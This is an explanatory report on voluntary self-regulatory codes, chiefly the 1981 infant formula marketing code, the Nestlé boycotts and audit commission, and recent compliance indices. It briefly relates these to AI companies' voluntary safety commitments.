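# Voluntary health codes in four industries and what they predict for AI safety commitments

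## How voluntary codes work and how their record can be read

A voluntary code is a written set of rules that companies agree to follow although no law requires them to. Such codes are the main tool of self-regulation, in which an industry writes, checks or enforces its own rules. The best-known codes in public health cover infant formula, cigarettes, alcohol and medicines. The British medicines industry wrote its first code in 1958, and the international code for infant formula dates from 1981, so researchers have had decades to compare what these companies promised with what they did.

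Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made similar promises since 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes their commitments to the White House, which include testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting them against theft and reporting publicly on their limits. Individual companies have added safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), all these promises are enforced through reputation, contract and bilateral pressure rather than government action.

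### The parts of a code

Whoever writes a voluntary code usually keeps the power to change it. Trade associations wrote the medicines codes of Britain and Sweden and have revised both many times, according to *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015). The infant formula code came from outside the industry. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, adopted it and has updated it by resolution, so no manufacturer can weaken it on its own. AI companies, by contrast, revise their commitments unilaterally, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

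Coverage is the share of companies, products and practices to which a code applies, and it can look large or small depending on whether one counts firms, facilities or output. Responsible Care, an environmental and safety programme that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in 1989, covered 130 of roughly 1,500 chemical firms in 1990. But these were large firms that owned about a third of the industry's facilities, and the association's members produced most of its output, according to King and Lenox (2000) in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Products can also fall outside a code. The British medicines code applies only to prescription drugs, and a different association runs a separate code for medicines sold without a prescription.

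Monitoring means looking for breaches. A breach is conduct that, in the judgement of a named body or study, breaks a rule of the code. Under Responsible Care, each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. In Sweden, the medicines trade association appoints a physician who examines advertisements on his or her own initiative and acts on complaints. State agencies can also monitor, as can watchdogs, which are organisations outside industry and government that look for breaches and publish them. An audit is a deeper check in which someone with access to a company's records or staff assesses the company against set criteria.

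In Sweden, a physician decides most cases involving suspicious advertisements. Appeals go to a committee with a chairperson and eleven members: six from industry, three for the general public and two medical experts. *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden* notes that the trade association appoints all of them, although it consults outside bodies about the public and medical seats.

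A sanction is the penalty a company faces after a ruling that it breached the code. The British medicines bodies can charge a company money, order an audit or reprimand it in public. Responsible Care's rules allowed expulsion, but at the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the code. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

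### Why companies sign

Many codes are a response to regulatory threat, the prospect of a binding law if voluntary rules are absent or fail. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) gives an example. In 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against "bill shock", an unexpectedly large phone bill. The wireless industry's association revised its code to give customers free usage alerts, and the commission put its rule on hold while reserving the right to act if companies did not comply. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found statistical evidence for the same motive in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). They took growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals as membership grew.

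Companies in the same industry also share a reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so no firm could repair its reputation alone. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, observed that these codes arose in industries that citizens and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

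A company that gives up a profitable form of advertising alone loses customers to competitors that continue, whereas a common rule lets all of them stop together. This is why business accounts of self-regulation refer to a "level playing field". Some firms instead want an advantage over their rivals. *Healthy people and healthy profits?*, an analysis of how companies influence chronic disease, lists standing out from competitors that do not take part among the uses of voluntary action.

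The OECD's 23 case studies are reasonable evidence of these motives but poor evidence of results. Governments, businesses and civil society groups supplied the material, most of it was not independently evaluated, and the selection leaves out areas where self-regulation had not worked.

### When a promise holds

A company can have a reason to sign a code without having a reason to comply with it. If a legislature shelves a bill because an industry has adopted a code, every company in the industry avoids the law, including those that break the code's rules and those that never signed. But each company bears its own cost of complying. A company may even gain more from breaking the rules as others comply, because fewer competitors then use the forbidden method.

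Economists distinguish two ways a voluntary code can weaken. Under adverse selection, companies with something to hide join because membership makes them look like everyone else. Under moral hazard, companies make less effort after joining because membership protects them. King and Lenox found signs of adverse selection in Responsible Care, where companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members.

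The economist Gary Becker gave the underlying calculation its standard form in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay of 1968 that appeared again in a 1974 collection. People offend, he assumed, when they expect more from the offence than from other uses of their time and resources. The same reasoning fits a company and its promise. Let G be the gain from a breach, p the chance that someone detects it and a judge confirms it, and F the penalty, counting every cost that follows, from a fine to lost sales. The company collects G either way and pays F with probability p, so a breach is worth G − pF on average. Breaking the promise does not pay when

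G < p × F

Under the deterrence condition, a company keeps a promise when the gain from breaking it is smaller than the penalty times the chance of detection. Becker's formula uses utility instead of money, so it accounts for attitudes to risk. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) treats the simple product of penalty and chance of detection as a first approximation.

A hypothetical company could earn an extra €200,000 by handing out free samples that its code forbids. If monitors catch one breach in ten and the penalty is €500,000, the expected penalty is €50,000 and cheating pays. If they catch half of all breaches, the expected penalty rises to €250,000 and cheating no longer pays. Raising the penalty to €2.5 million at the original detection rate has the same effect.

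Actual charges for breaching the medicines codes have been small. Zetterqvist and colleagues put them at about 0.0051% of annual sales in Britain and 0.014% in Sweden, where the trade association could supply figures only for 2009 to 2012. At the British rate, the charges alone made breaches unprofitable on average only if all breaches, detected and undetected, together earned less than about €5 per €100,000 of sales. This calculation leaves out bad publicity, which may have added a good deal to the penalty.

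A voluntary scheme cannot simply raise the penalty F until the condition holds. Antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors may agree to impose, and a member that faces a heavy one can resign. From 1985 the US Direct Marketing Association kept a list of people who did not want telemarketing calls, but it could punish only its own members. The OECD reports that the government judged the scheme ineffective and wrote a binding rule with civil penalties. Severe penalties for minor breaches can also remove the deterrent to major ones. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Similarly, a code that expelled members for any breach would give them no reason to stop at a minor one.

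The threat of a law is a much heavier penalty than a fine. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*, a paper on salt reduction in Australia and Britain, treats that threat as an incentive both to write a code and to comply with it. The incentive to comply is weaker for a single company than for the industry as a whole, because the company weighs only its own share of the damage a law would do and the chance that its own breach will be the one that provokes the legislature.

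Some scholars think this account overstates the importance of sanctions. They argue that embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new professional norms and the exchange of useful methods can change conduct without a fine. The deterrence condition can account for these effects, since shame adds to F and a method that saves money lowers G. Finding out whether such informal pressure is strong enough requires measuring compliance, which is harder than it looks.

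### Three traps in compliance figures

**Breach counts depend on how much conduct is checked.** Between 2004 and 2012, the Swedish medicines bodies found 536 cases in breach and the British ones found 597, although British drug sales were several times larger. The bodies' own active monitoring produced 47% of the Swedish complaints but only 0.2% of the British ones, or two complaints in nine years. Companies in Britain may have committed fewer breaches relative to sales, or the British bodies may have looked for them less. Weak monitoring lowers both the chance of detection and the number of breaches recorded, so a code can have few recorded breaches even if it deters nobody.

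The opposite mistake is to treat an increase in research as an increase in misconduct. *Global evidence of persistent violations of the International Code of Marketing* (Genevieve Becker, Zambrano and colleagues, 2022) covers 153 studies of infant formula marketing: two from the 1980s, 12 from the 1990s, 26 from the 2000s and 113 since 2010. The studies used different tools, and their samples of mothers and carers ranged from six people to 6,102. The review included only studies that reported specific breaches, so it would have excluded a survey that looked for breaches and found none. It is strong evidence that breaches persist in many countries, but it gives little indication of how common they are.

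Knowing how many checks were made helps in interpreting a result, but it is not enough. The US Federal Trade Commission reported that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants for truthful labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases. Stigler complained that the agency had no criterion for judging such totals.

**Codes can measure written policy instead of practice.** Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but set no emissions targets. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by redesigning its production or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices. A compliance rate under such a code counts the programmes firms have adopted, which may not have reduced pollution.

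Documents can also make conduct look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues scored 16 AI companies solely on what the companies had published. Eleven received zero for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but a company may guard those files well and have security reasons for not describing how. Surveying customers gives better evidence of what companies do. British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, and a government department's survey of consumers the next year found that the lenders did not fully abide by them.

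**Not knowing what would have happened without the code.** King and Lenox tracked toxic emissions at 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighting each substance by its toxicity and adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, which could have been presented as proof that its voluntary code, Responsible Care, had worked. But members improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant in a model that controlled for fixed differences between firms, so it is safer to conclude that membership brought no visible gain than that it did harm.

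Even a comparison with non-members can mislead. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention on the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss that effect. The result of Maxwell and colleagues raises the opposite worry, that a code may be credited with improvements caused by the threat of regulation. That threat can lead an industry to write a code and also lead firms to clean up on their own.

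King and Lenox could attempt the comparison only because US factories had to report their toxic releases to the government, whether or not they belonged to the programme. They wrote that an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

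## Infant formula: the Nestlé boycott, the 1981 Code and the company's own audit commission

The first international marketing code covered infant formula. The World Health Assembly adopted it in 1981, four years into a consumer boycott of Nestlé, the largest manufacturer. Nestlé then promised to follow the Code and paid for a commission to check that it did. Campaigners called off the boycott in 1984 and began a new one in 1988 over free supplies to hospitals, which the 1984 settlement had not clearly limited.

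### The health concern and the boycott

Doctors had criticised the promotion of formula in poor countries since at least 1939, when Cicely Williams gave a speech in Singapore called "Milk and Murder". Parents need clean water and sterile bottles to prepare formula safely, and many had neither. Some also diluted the powder to save money. McGraw Hill's *Nestlé*, a business-school case, describes a mother who made one can last two weeks for two children, although it held enough to feed one four-month-old properly for less than three days. Free samples were also dangerous because a mother who uses them may stop producing breast milk and then has to buy formula.

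Companies promoted infant formula heavily. In August 1974 Nestlé broadcast 135 30-second advertisements for one brand in Sierra Leone, according to Multinational Monitor's *Corporate Crime & Violence* (1987). Companies also employed "milk nurses", sales agents in nursing uniforms who visited new mothers at home and in hospital.

Nestlé replied that it had never recommended the bottle over the breast. It argued that some mothers could not breastfeed and that older babies needed extra food, for which the local alternative was often a contaminated gruel. According to *Infant Formula*, a sceptical article in the magazine Reason, nobody had established a causal link between formula marketing and infant deaths. Formula mixed with dirty water can make a baby ill whatever led the mother to buy it, so the uncertainty was about how many mothers had stopped breastfeeding because of the marketing.

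In 1974 the British charity War on Want published *The Baby Killer*, a report on the infant formula trade, and a Swiss group translated it under the title *Nestlé Kills Babies*. Nestlé sued the group for libel and won. But the judge fined the activists only a nominal amount and criticised the company's marketing ethics, according to *The Build Up to the Nestlé Boycott*, a history from the campaigners' side by the World Alliance for Breastfeeding Action.

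The Infant Formula Action Coalition (INFACT), which grew out of a student centre in Minnesota, launched the boycott on 4 July 1977. It demanded that Nestlé stop advertising formula to consumers in developing countries, withdraw its milk nurses, end free supplies and stop promoting formula through doctors and hospitals. It also campaigned for a US Senate hearing, which Edward Kennedy chaired on 23 May 1978. Kennedy asked whether families without clean water, an adequate income or a literate parent could safely use a product that required all three. The head of Nestlé's Brazilian business told the senators that the campaign was part of a worldwide conspiracy against free enterprise.

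Manufacturers had meanwhile written their own code through a new trade body, the International Council of Infant Food Industries. In October 1979 the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, the UN children's fund, hosted about 150 representatives of governments, companies and campaign groups in Geneva. The meeting rejected the industry's code and asked WHO and UNICEF to organise the drafting of an international one. Campaigners who attended founded the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), a watchdog that had 100 member organisations in 67 countries by 1983.

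The companies had agreed in Geneva to follow the meeting's recommendations, which included an end to sales promotion to the public. According to the campaigners' chronology, Nestlé and three US manufacturers withdrew that pledge within four months, at hearings in the House of Representatives.

### What the Code forbids and whom it binds

The Assembly adopted the World Health Organization's *International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (1981) on 21 May 1981 by 118 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The Code covers bottles, teats and breast-milk substitutes, which are any foods marketed as a partial or total replacement for breast milk. WHO guidance clarified in 2016 that these substitutes include milks for children up to age three.

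Companies may sell these products, but the Code rules out most ways of promoting them:

- They should not advertise to the public, give mothers samples or gifts, or offer discount coupons and special displays in shops. Marketing staff should not seek contact with pregnant women or mothers.
- They should not promote products in hospitals and clinics or supply nurses to do so. Health workers may receive scientific and factual information, but no inducements to promote a product.
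- They should not pay marketing staff bonuses based on sales of these products.
- Formula labels must state that breastfeeding is superior and warn of the hazards of improper preparation. They must not show pictures of babies.

Article 6.6, on donations, is less clear. Companies may give formula to "institutions or organizations" or sell it to them at low prices, but only for infants "who have to be fed on breast-milk substitutes". They must not use such donations as a sales inducement. The Code does not define which infants these are or create a body to decide whether a donation is an inducement.

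The Assembly adopted the Code as a recommendation, although WHO's constitution allowed it to adopt a regulation that would have bound member states. Clark (2021), in *After decades of advocacy, the Code provided new tools to protect breastfeeding*, writes that the United States and other industrialised countries pressed for the weaker form. American delegates gave others the impression that they would then vote in favour, but the United States cast the only vote against. The Reagan administration argued that the Code conflicted with antitrust law and restricted trade unfairly, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nestle yields to UN formula code*.

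A company has to follow the Code only where a country has written it into law or the company has pledged to follow it. By the end of 1983, only 25 of WHO's 157 members had national codes. Under Article 11, governments are responsible for monitoring, and manufacturers should check their own conduct "independently of any other measures". Campaign groups are supposed to report breaches to the company and the authorities, but the Code contains no sanction for a company that ignores these reports.

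### Nestlé's audit commission

In March 1982 Nestlé announced that it would follow national codes where they existed and its own written instructions, based on the international Code, elsewhere. It also announced a committee to audit investigations of alleged breaches. Frantz (1982), a vice president of Nestlé's US subsidiary Stouffer, described the plan in a letter to organisations that had supported the boycott. Two clergymen and two paediatricians or health scientists would serve under a chairman of international stature. They would report their findings to Nestlé, the complainant and the health ministry of the country concerned. Frantz asked the organisations to repeal their boycott resolutions at once, although Nestlé had not yet named any members.

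Outsiders doubted the instructions themselves. Multinational Monitor (1982) reported that James Grant, the head of UNICEF, wrote to Nestlé in May of his "serious misgivings" about how it interpreted significant parts of the Code. The same month Nestlé set up the committee as the Nestlé Infant Formula Audit Commission, chaired by Edmund Muskie, a former senator and secretary of state with a reputation for integrity.

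The commission worked from formal complaints submitted by groups such as INFACT. It heard both sides, issued a decision and recommended what Nestlé should do. It could not compel the company to act, so it relied on Nestlé's cooperation and on publicity. Critics objected that the procedure took so much time that only a multinational could spare it.

The commission's clearest achievement came early, in October 1982, when Nestlé accepted its recommended changes to the company's marketing instructions. The revised instructions barred Nestlé from employing milk nurses, also known as mothercraft nurses, and told staff to discourage shops from promoting formula. They also limited free supplies to children who could not breastfeed. Douglas Johnson, INFACT's chairman, welcomed "some significant changes" but still considered the instructions inadequate.

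On the day Nestlé presented the new instructions, INFACT announced that it had found 30 breaches in eight countries, including free samples and promotion to mothers in hospitals. Millar's *Nestle Claiming New Reforms* reported that Muskie, answering questions at the company's press conference, said the commission could not give Nestlé a clean bill of health in the field "because we do not monitor the field". The chance of detection, which is part of the deterrence condition, depended almost entirely on campaigners with the money and contacts to look for breaches abroad.

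The penalty depended on publicity, which the commission did not always seek. In June 1983 it issued the first of its quarterly reports to rule on specific complaints, and some of the rulings went against Nestlé. The commission had held a press conference for each earlier report but held none for this one, according to *Behind the Boycotts* (1983), an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson.

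The same article set out the main doubts about the commission's independence. Nestlé financed the commission, and Jack Greenwald, a lawyer from Muskie's firm who worked on its staff, would not disclose its budget or Muskie's pay. The commission also advised Nestlé on how to carry out its decisions, so it might later have to judge conduct it had helped to plan. Unnamed insiders quoted in the article said Muskie sometimes referred to Nestlé as "we". Their claim deserves less weight than the funding and the double role, which were matters of record.

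Greenwald argued that compliance was reducing the company's sales. He said Nestlé had held half of the Singapore market and lost much of it after reforming its practices. According to the McGraw Hill case, however, Nestlé kept its overall share of the developing-country market after it stopped advertising to consumers. Both accounts may be accurate if other promotion, such as free supplies to hospitals, made up for the lost advertising in most places.

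Muskie and Greenwald (1986), in *The Nestle Infant Formula Audit Commission as a Model*, described the commission as an innovation that was very risky for Nestlé and instrumental in settling the controversy. They were defending their own work, but some evidence supports them. The commission persuaded Nestlé to tighten its rules, and even the campaigners' history, World Alliance for Breastfeeding Action's *Taking on Goliath*, credits the commission's members with pressing for revisions, though it also accuses them of accepting some lax readings of the Code. But the way the boycott ended suggests that the commission played a smaller role than Muskie and Greenwald claimed.

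### The settlement of 1984

In October 1983 Nestlé declared it had beaten the boycott. That autumn INFACT began a new campaign against Taster's Choice coffee, the company's most important US product, and gathered 60,000 signatures in Boston in three months. Nestlé entered direct negotiations in December. By then the International Nestlé Boycott Committee, which negotiated for the campaign groups, had reduced its demands to four: hazard warnings on labels, complete information in educational material, no personal gifts to health workers, and limits on free supplies to hospitals.

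These disputes remained unresolved after a year and a half of the commission's work. UNICEF explained what the disputed passages meant, sometimes contradicting both sides, and the two sides then resolved enough of the disputes to sign a joint statement on 25 January 1984. The commission had probably narrowed the quarrel by improving Nestlé's instructions, but settling it required an interpreter that neither side paid.

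The campaign group INFACT later estimated that Nestlé earned about $40 million a year from the practices the boycott opposed. Summa (1988) reported the organisers' estimate that the boycott cost Nestlé up to $5.8 million in lost revenue over its whole course. On those figures, lost sales alone were far too small to make the practices unprofitable.

The boycott's other costs to Nestlé were larger than its lost coffee sales. Campaigners put the annual budget for the company's counter-campaign at more than $20 million, and the boycott threatened a plan to raise the US share of its worldwide income from 18% to 30%. All of these numbers are rough and come from one side of the dispute, but they suggest that Nestlé settled more to protect its reputation and its American expansion than to recover those sales.

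The boycott committee first suspended the boycott for six months while INFACT coordinated monitoring. In October 1984 the committee reviewed a survey of ten countries, found that Nestlé was not yet fully complying but was acting in good faith, and ended the boycott. European groups had objected to the January settlement because it did not cover Nestlé's marketing in Western Europe.

The final statement described three of the four disputes as under control. The fourth concerned free supplies, and the parties still had no definition of the infants who "have to be fed" on formula. They left governments to write one, with advice from WHO and UNICEF. Nestlé added that no company could on its own end discharge packs, the formula hospitals give mothers when they leave. The campaigners gave up the boycott, their strongest means of pressure, before anyone had settled the limits of a practice they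 had opposed since 1977.

### Free supplies and the second boycott

In 1985 INFACT, which had led the boycott, turned to campaigning against General Electric and the production of nuclear arms. Staff who wanted to continue the work on formula left in January 1986 and formed what became Action for Corporate Accountability, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Action for Corporate Accountability*. Monitoring continued through the split. One campaigner told Multinational Monitor (1986) that there had been "some life-saving changes" but that companies were still delivering massive quantities of free formula to maternity wards.

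The rules became stricter in the same period. Experts convened by WHO and UNICEF concluded in December 1985 that maternity wards needed only small amounts of formula and should buy them through normal channels. The World Health Assembly adopted a resolution to that effect in May 1986. Nestlé maintained that the resolution did not apply to it and that Article 6.6 of the original Code allowed donations.

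Nestlé had a reasonable case that hospitals could receive free formula under the Code. Halfdan Mahler, who headed WHO when the Assembly adopted the Code, said that "institutions" in Article 6.6 meant orphanages and similar agencies, not hospitals. But the article is in a chapter on health care systems, and the Code defines a health care system as institutions and organisations engaged in health care. The boycott committee had also accepted "the limited use of free supplies within hospitals" in a statement it signed in 1984.

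Nestlé's case was weaker on the purpose of the donations. Thad Jackson, who handled the issue for the company, said that ending promotion unilaterally would be "economic suicide", which is hard to reconcile with calling the supplies charity. Tim Smith, of a church group that pressed companies on social issues, said Nestlé gave away no formula in Brazil, where it had no competitors. If he was right, the donations depended on competition for customers rather than on infants' needs.

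Action for Corporate Accountability and IBFAN gathered further evidence of breaches in 1987 and 1988. In June 1988 Action gave Nestlé and another manufacturer, American Home Products, until 4 October to present a plan for ending free supplies. Neither did, and Action announced a new boycott that day, four years to the day after the first one ended. It targeted Nestlé's Taster's Choice and Coffee-mate, and American Home Products' painkillers Anacin and Advil. Both companies denied the accusations and said they were complying with WHO and national codes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Group Urges Renewal of Nestle Boycott*.

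Muskie's commission sided with Nestlé, reporting in November 1988 that hospitals were not receiving excessive quantities and were using the company's request forms properly, and that Article 6.6 permitted the supplies. It cited fact-finding missions in Asia, Africa and Central America. Action replied that the commission had done no formal on-site monitoring of Nestlé's marketing since early 1984. The commission continued to handle complaints. *Box 159-160*, a Bates College catalogue entry for Muskie's papers, lists full commission files from April 1990. The records end in 1994, so the commission probably closed in the early 1990s.

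Nestlé made its main concessions under pressure. During the first boycott, it rewrote its instructions, changed its labels and accepted UNICEF's help with the disputed passages. Its next known step on free supplies was to announce in July 1988, a few weeks after Action's ultimatum, that it would stop promotional supplies in Thailand. Between the boycott and that announcement, free supplies continued despite a resolution against them.

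The timing is consistent with the promise weakening once the boycott ended, but does not prove that it did. No one had measured Nestlé's conduct in the same way before and after 1984, and Sethi (1994), in *Code Compliance By The Infant Formula Industry*, considered the claims of both the industry and its critics "highly suspect". Competition is another possible explanation. Nestlé had warned in 1984 that it could not give up discharge packs on its own, and the first boycott had put no direct pressure on its rivals. The second boycott partly addressed that objection by also naming American Home Products.

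The settlement also left campaigners with no penalty milder than a new boycott. They could complain to a commission that Nestlé paid for or rebuild a coalition whose leading organisation had turned to other work. A suspended boycott with fixed review dates would have preserved the threat with less effort. The boycott committee had used that arrangement for part of 1984 but gave it up before the dispute over hospital supplies was resolved.

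## Infant formula: four decades of measured compliance

Since the 1984 settlement, researchers have found breaches in every region of the world, using standard checklists, surveys and company scores based on the text of the Code. In the largest recent comparison, the best of 18 manufacturers scored 37%. Countries with stronger laws tend to have less formula promotion and more breastfeeding, but whether the laws cause the difference is less certain.

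### What the published studies recorded

Becker and colleagues reviewed 153 studies from at least 95 countries. Advertising in print, broadcast and social media was the most common subject, with 96 studies, followed by labels with 86 and free samples or gifts with 77. Only 34 covered free or cheap supplies to health facilities, the practice behind the second Nestlé boycott.

Most of the studies date from 2010 or later, and the review suggests several reasons for this other than a rise in misconduct. More countries had adopted rules that could be monitored, technical guidance had improved, digital tools had made data easier to collect, and funders were spending more on monitoring. Only a survey repeated with the same method in the same places could show whether breaches had become more frequent.

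The types of breach reported in the studies are a little more informative than their number. Six of the 12 studies from the 1990s reported free or cheap supplies, compared with 20 of the 113 since 2010. Growing-up milks, which companies sell for children aged one to three, were covered in 3 of the 1990s studies and 60 of those since 2010. The number of studies of digital media rose from 5 to 44 in a decade. Researchers' interests may have changed as well as companies' methods, so these figures are only a rough guide to what companies were doing.

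The studies' funding could also be a reason for scepticism. Among studies that named a funder, philanthropic foundations and UN agencies were the most common, and the UN agencies concerned with child health have campaigned for the Code. But much of the evidence is easy to check, because anyone who can read a formula label can see whether it carries the required statement on breastfeeding.

### Eighteen companies in five countries

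The most detailed comparison of manufacturers is the *BMS Index 2024* (2024) from the Access to Nutrition Initiative (ATNI), a non-profit organisation that rates food companies. It covers 18 companies with an estimated 76% of global sales of breast-milk substitutes. Each company receives one score for its policies, management systems and openness, and another for its marketing in up to five countries: China, Germany, Indonesia, the United States and Viet Nam. A score of 100% means full alignment with the Code and later World Health Assembly resolutions.

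FrieslandCampina, a Dutch dairy company, had the highest total, at 37%. Danone, Hain Celestial, H&H and Nestlé scored between 20% and 33%, five others scored lower but above zero, and the other eight scored zero.

A company can score zero even if monitors found no bad marketing. Hero and Lactalis did, although ATNI attributed all 1,614 incidents it found to the other 16 companies. They probably scored zero because they had no policy to assess, since only eight of the 18 companies had one on marketing these products.

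An incident in this index is an advertisement, shop promotion or label that breaks at least one rule. Of the 1,614 incidents, 980 (61%) appeared online, 496 were labels and 138 were in traditional media, mostly television. The total understates the number of rules broken, because one label may break several. A missing sentence on a label also counts the same as a television advertisement.

ATNI reports how many labels it checked, so its finding that 98% broke at least one rule is a true breach rate. Many breaches were omissions. More than 86% of Nestlé's faulty labels lacked a statement on the importance of breastfeeding exclusively for six months and continuing for two years or more. Four Nestlé products in Indonesia met every labelling requirement, which suggests that companies can follow the rules. Advertising has no comparable rate because any advertisement for these milks to the public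 breaches the Code.

ATNI bought label images from a data provider and asked companies for better ones where the images were unclear. Danone said that three products with missing images were no longer on its list, but ATNI found them on sale and promoted in China and kept them in its assessment. Danone and Nestlé also said they had no contracts with the Chinese online retailers that were promoting their products. ATNI accepted this objection and left those promotions out of its count for China, although parents could see them.

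### Nestlé and Danone: policy against practice

Nestlé and Danone both scored far higher for their written policies than for their marketing practices. ATNI's *BMS Index 2024 Nestlé* (2024) gives Nestlé 35.7% for policy and 6.6% for practice. ATNI's *Danone Scorecard BMS Index 2024* (2024) gives Danone 38.8% for policy and 8.3% for practice.

A company's practice score is the average of its country scores, which follow a coarse scale. A company gets 100% in a country where monitors find no incidents, 66% for one to ten, 33% for 11 to 20, and 0% for more than 20.

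| Country | Nestlé incidents | Nestlé score | Danone incidents | Danone score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 44 | 0% | 51 | 0% |
| Germany | 32 | 0% | 80 | 0% |
| Indonesia | 84 | 0% | 148 | 0% |
| United States | 17 | 33% | 11 | 33% |
| Viet Nam | 42 | 0% | not assessed | – |
| Total or average | 219 | 6.6% | 290 | 8.3% |

Both companies earned their entire practice score in the United States, where neither sells much formula. Danone scored higher despite having more incidents in fewer countries, because ATNI averaged its 33% over four countries instead of five. The scale also hides improvement, since Danone could have cut its incidents in Indonesia from 148 to 21 without gaining a point. The incident counts are more informative than the practice scores, but they also favour companies with few products, because each faulty label counts as an incident.

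The policy scores fell mainly because of limited coverage. Before ATNI adjusted for coverage, Nestlé scored about 54% and Danone about 56%. Both companies' policies cover ordinary infant formula worldwide, but not formula for special medical purposes. They cover follow-up formula, sold for babies from six months to a year, only in "higher-risk" countries, and they don't cover growing-up milks anywhere.

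Danone scored 99.4% for implementing and monitoring its commitments, its highest score on any of 11 topics. It could score this high and still have 290 incidents because a company's internal monitoring is meant to detect departures from the company's own policy. Advertising a growing-up milk breaches the Code, as WHO clarified it in 2016, but Danone's policy does not forbid it, so better internal monitoring would not have stopped such advertisements.

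ATNI had also scored Nestlé and Danone in 2021, but their scores could have changed since then even if their conduct had not, because ATNI changed its assessment. The 2024 assessment added 11 companies to the wider group that ATNI rates, covered more countries and separated breast-milk substitutes from other baby foods. ATNI also revised its questions to cover social media, online shops and baby clubs, and added one on formula for special medical purposes.

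Individual policies are easier to compare over time. In 2021 Nestlé's infant formula policy covered only higher-risk countries, but by 2024 it applied worldwide. Danone's advertising commitments were the same in both years.

### The companies' reply and the FTSE4Good audits

Formula companies respond to such findings by saying that they follow national law and their own policies. ATNI's index cannot be used to refute this, because it measures marketing against the Code, not local law. Where a country has no law on growing-up milks, a company can breach the Code by advertising them on television without breaking the law or its own policy.

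The reply is weaker for labels, because Danone's faulty labels were most common on infant formula and follow-up milks, which its policy covers at least in part. Danone may still have followed its own rules, since ATNI scored its labelling commitments and systems at only 43.8%.

FTSE4Good, a family of stock market indices for companies that meet environmental and social standards, used audits instead of a survey of advertisements. It set 104 criteria for makers of breast-milk substitutes and hired the accounting firm PwC to check companies in selected countries. With a company's cooperation, an auditor can read staff instructions, training records and contracts, which a survey of advertisements would miss. But visits to a few countries reveal little about the others, and the auditor can report only on the criteria it was hired to check.

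Nestlé entered the index in 2011 and has presented its inclusion as evidence of responsible marketing. Removal would then have embarrassed the company publicly. IBFAN, a network of campaigners, objected that the criteria were weaker than the Code, so a company could meet them while still breaching the Code, and that Nestlé was using its inclusion for publicity.

IBFAN's objection is strongest on coverage. The scheme concentrated on higher-risk countries, where child death rates or malnutrition are high. It is reasonable to start where formula does the most harm, but passing on those terms does not show that a company follows the Code in general, because the Code applies everywhere. Muskie's audit commission had similarly judged Nestlé mainly against the company's own instructions.

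### The shift to growing-up milks and online marketing

Growing-up milks accounted for 893 of ATNI's 1,614 incidents, or about 55%, but around 40% of global sales of breast-milk substitutes. They appear to be promoted more than their share of sales would predict, though the comparison is rough because the incidents come from five countries. ATNI suggests that stricter rules on infant and follow-up formula are having an effect.

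That explanation is plausible, but company policies could produce the same pattern. Nestlé and Danone have promised to restrict the marketing of infant formula but have made no such promise for growing-up milks. To separate the effect of the law from that of the policies, researchers would have to compare each company's marketing in countries that regulate growing-up milks with its marketing in countries that do not.

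Such advertising matters because companies often sell several milks under one brand. In studies reviewed by Becker and colleagues, carers mistook toddler or follow-on milk advertisements and labels for those of formula suitable for young infants. In Indonesia, ATNI found 53 television advertisements for Danone products over six months. Ten were for growing-up milk, and 43 promoted a brand that also appears on other breast-milk substitutes. A company can therefore stop advertising its infant formula and still show parents the formula's brand name.

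Some countries' laws don't cover these products either, and ATNI urges governments to extend their laws to milks for children up to 36 months. Rules for online promotion are even rarer. Fewer than 20% of countries explicitly prohibit the promotion of breast-milk substitutes on digital platforms, according to the Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Regulating Digital Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes*. According to a World Health Assembly resolution, effective control would require specific legal duties for everyone involved in digital marketing, including influencers. The resolution also raises concerns about cross-border marketing, which a national inspector may have no power to stop.

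### Do stronger laws go with better conduct?

WHO scores each country's law from 0 to 100 by how much of the Code it contains. WHO's *Breastfeeding for a sustainable start in life* (2026) classes a law with 75 points or more as "substantially aligned", one with at least 50 but fewer than 75 as "moderately aligned", and one with fewer than 50 as having "some provisions". Countries that rely on voluntary agreements count as having no legal measures.

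In March 2024, 33 countries had substantially aligned laws, 40 had moderately aligned ones, 73 had some provisions and 48 had no legal measures, according to Dairy Business MEA's *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations* (2024). In WHO's Western Pacific region, eight countries had substantially aligned laws in February 2026 and ten had none. Changes in these counts do not always reflect new laws, because some countries in the region moved to a higher category after identifying older ones that were already in place.

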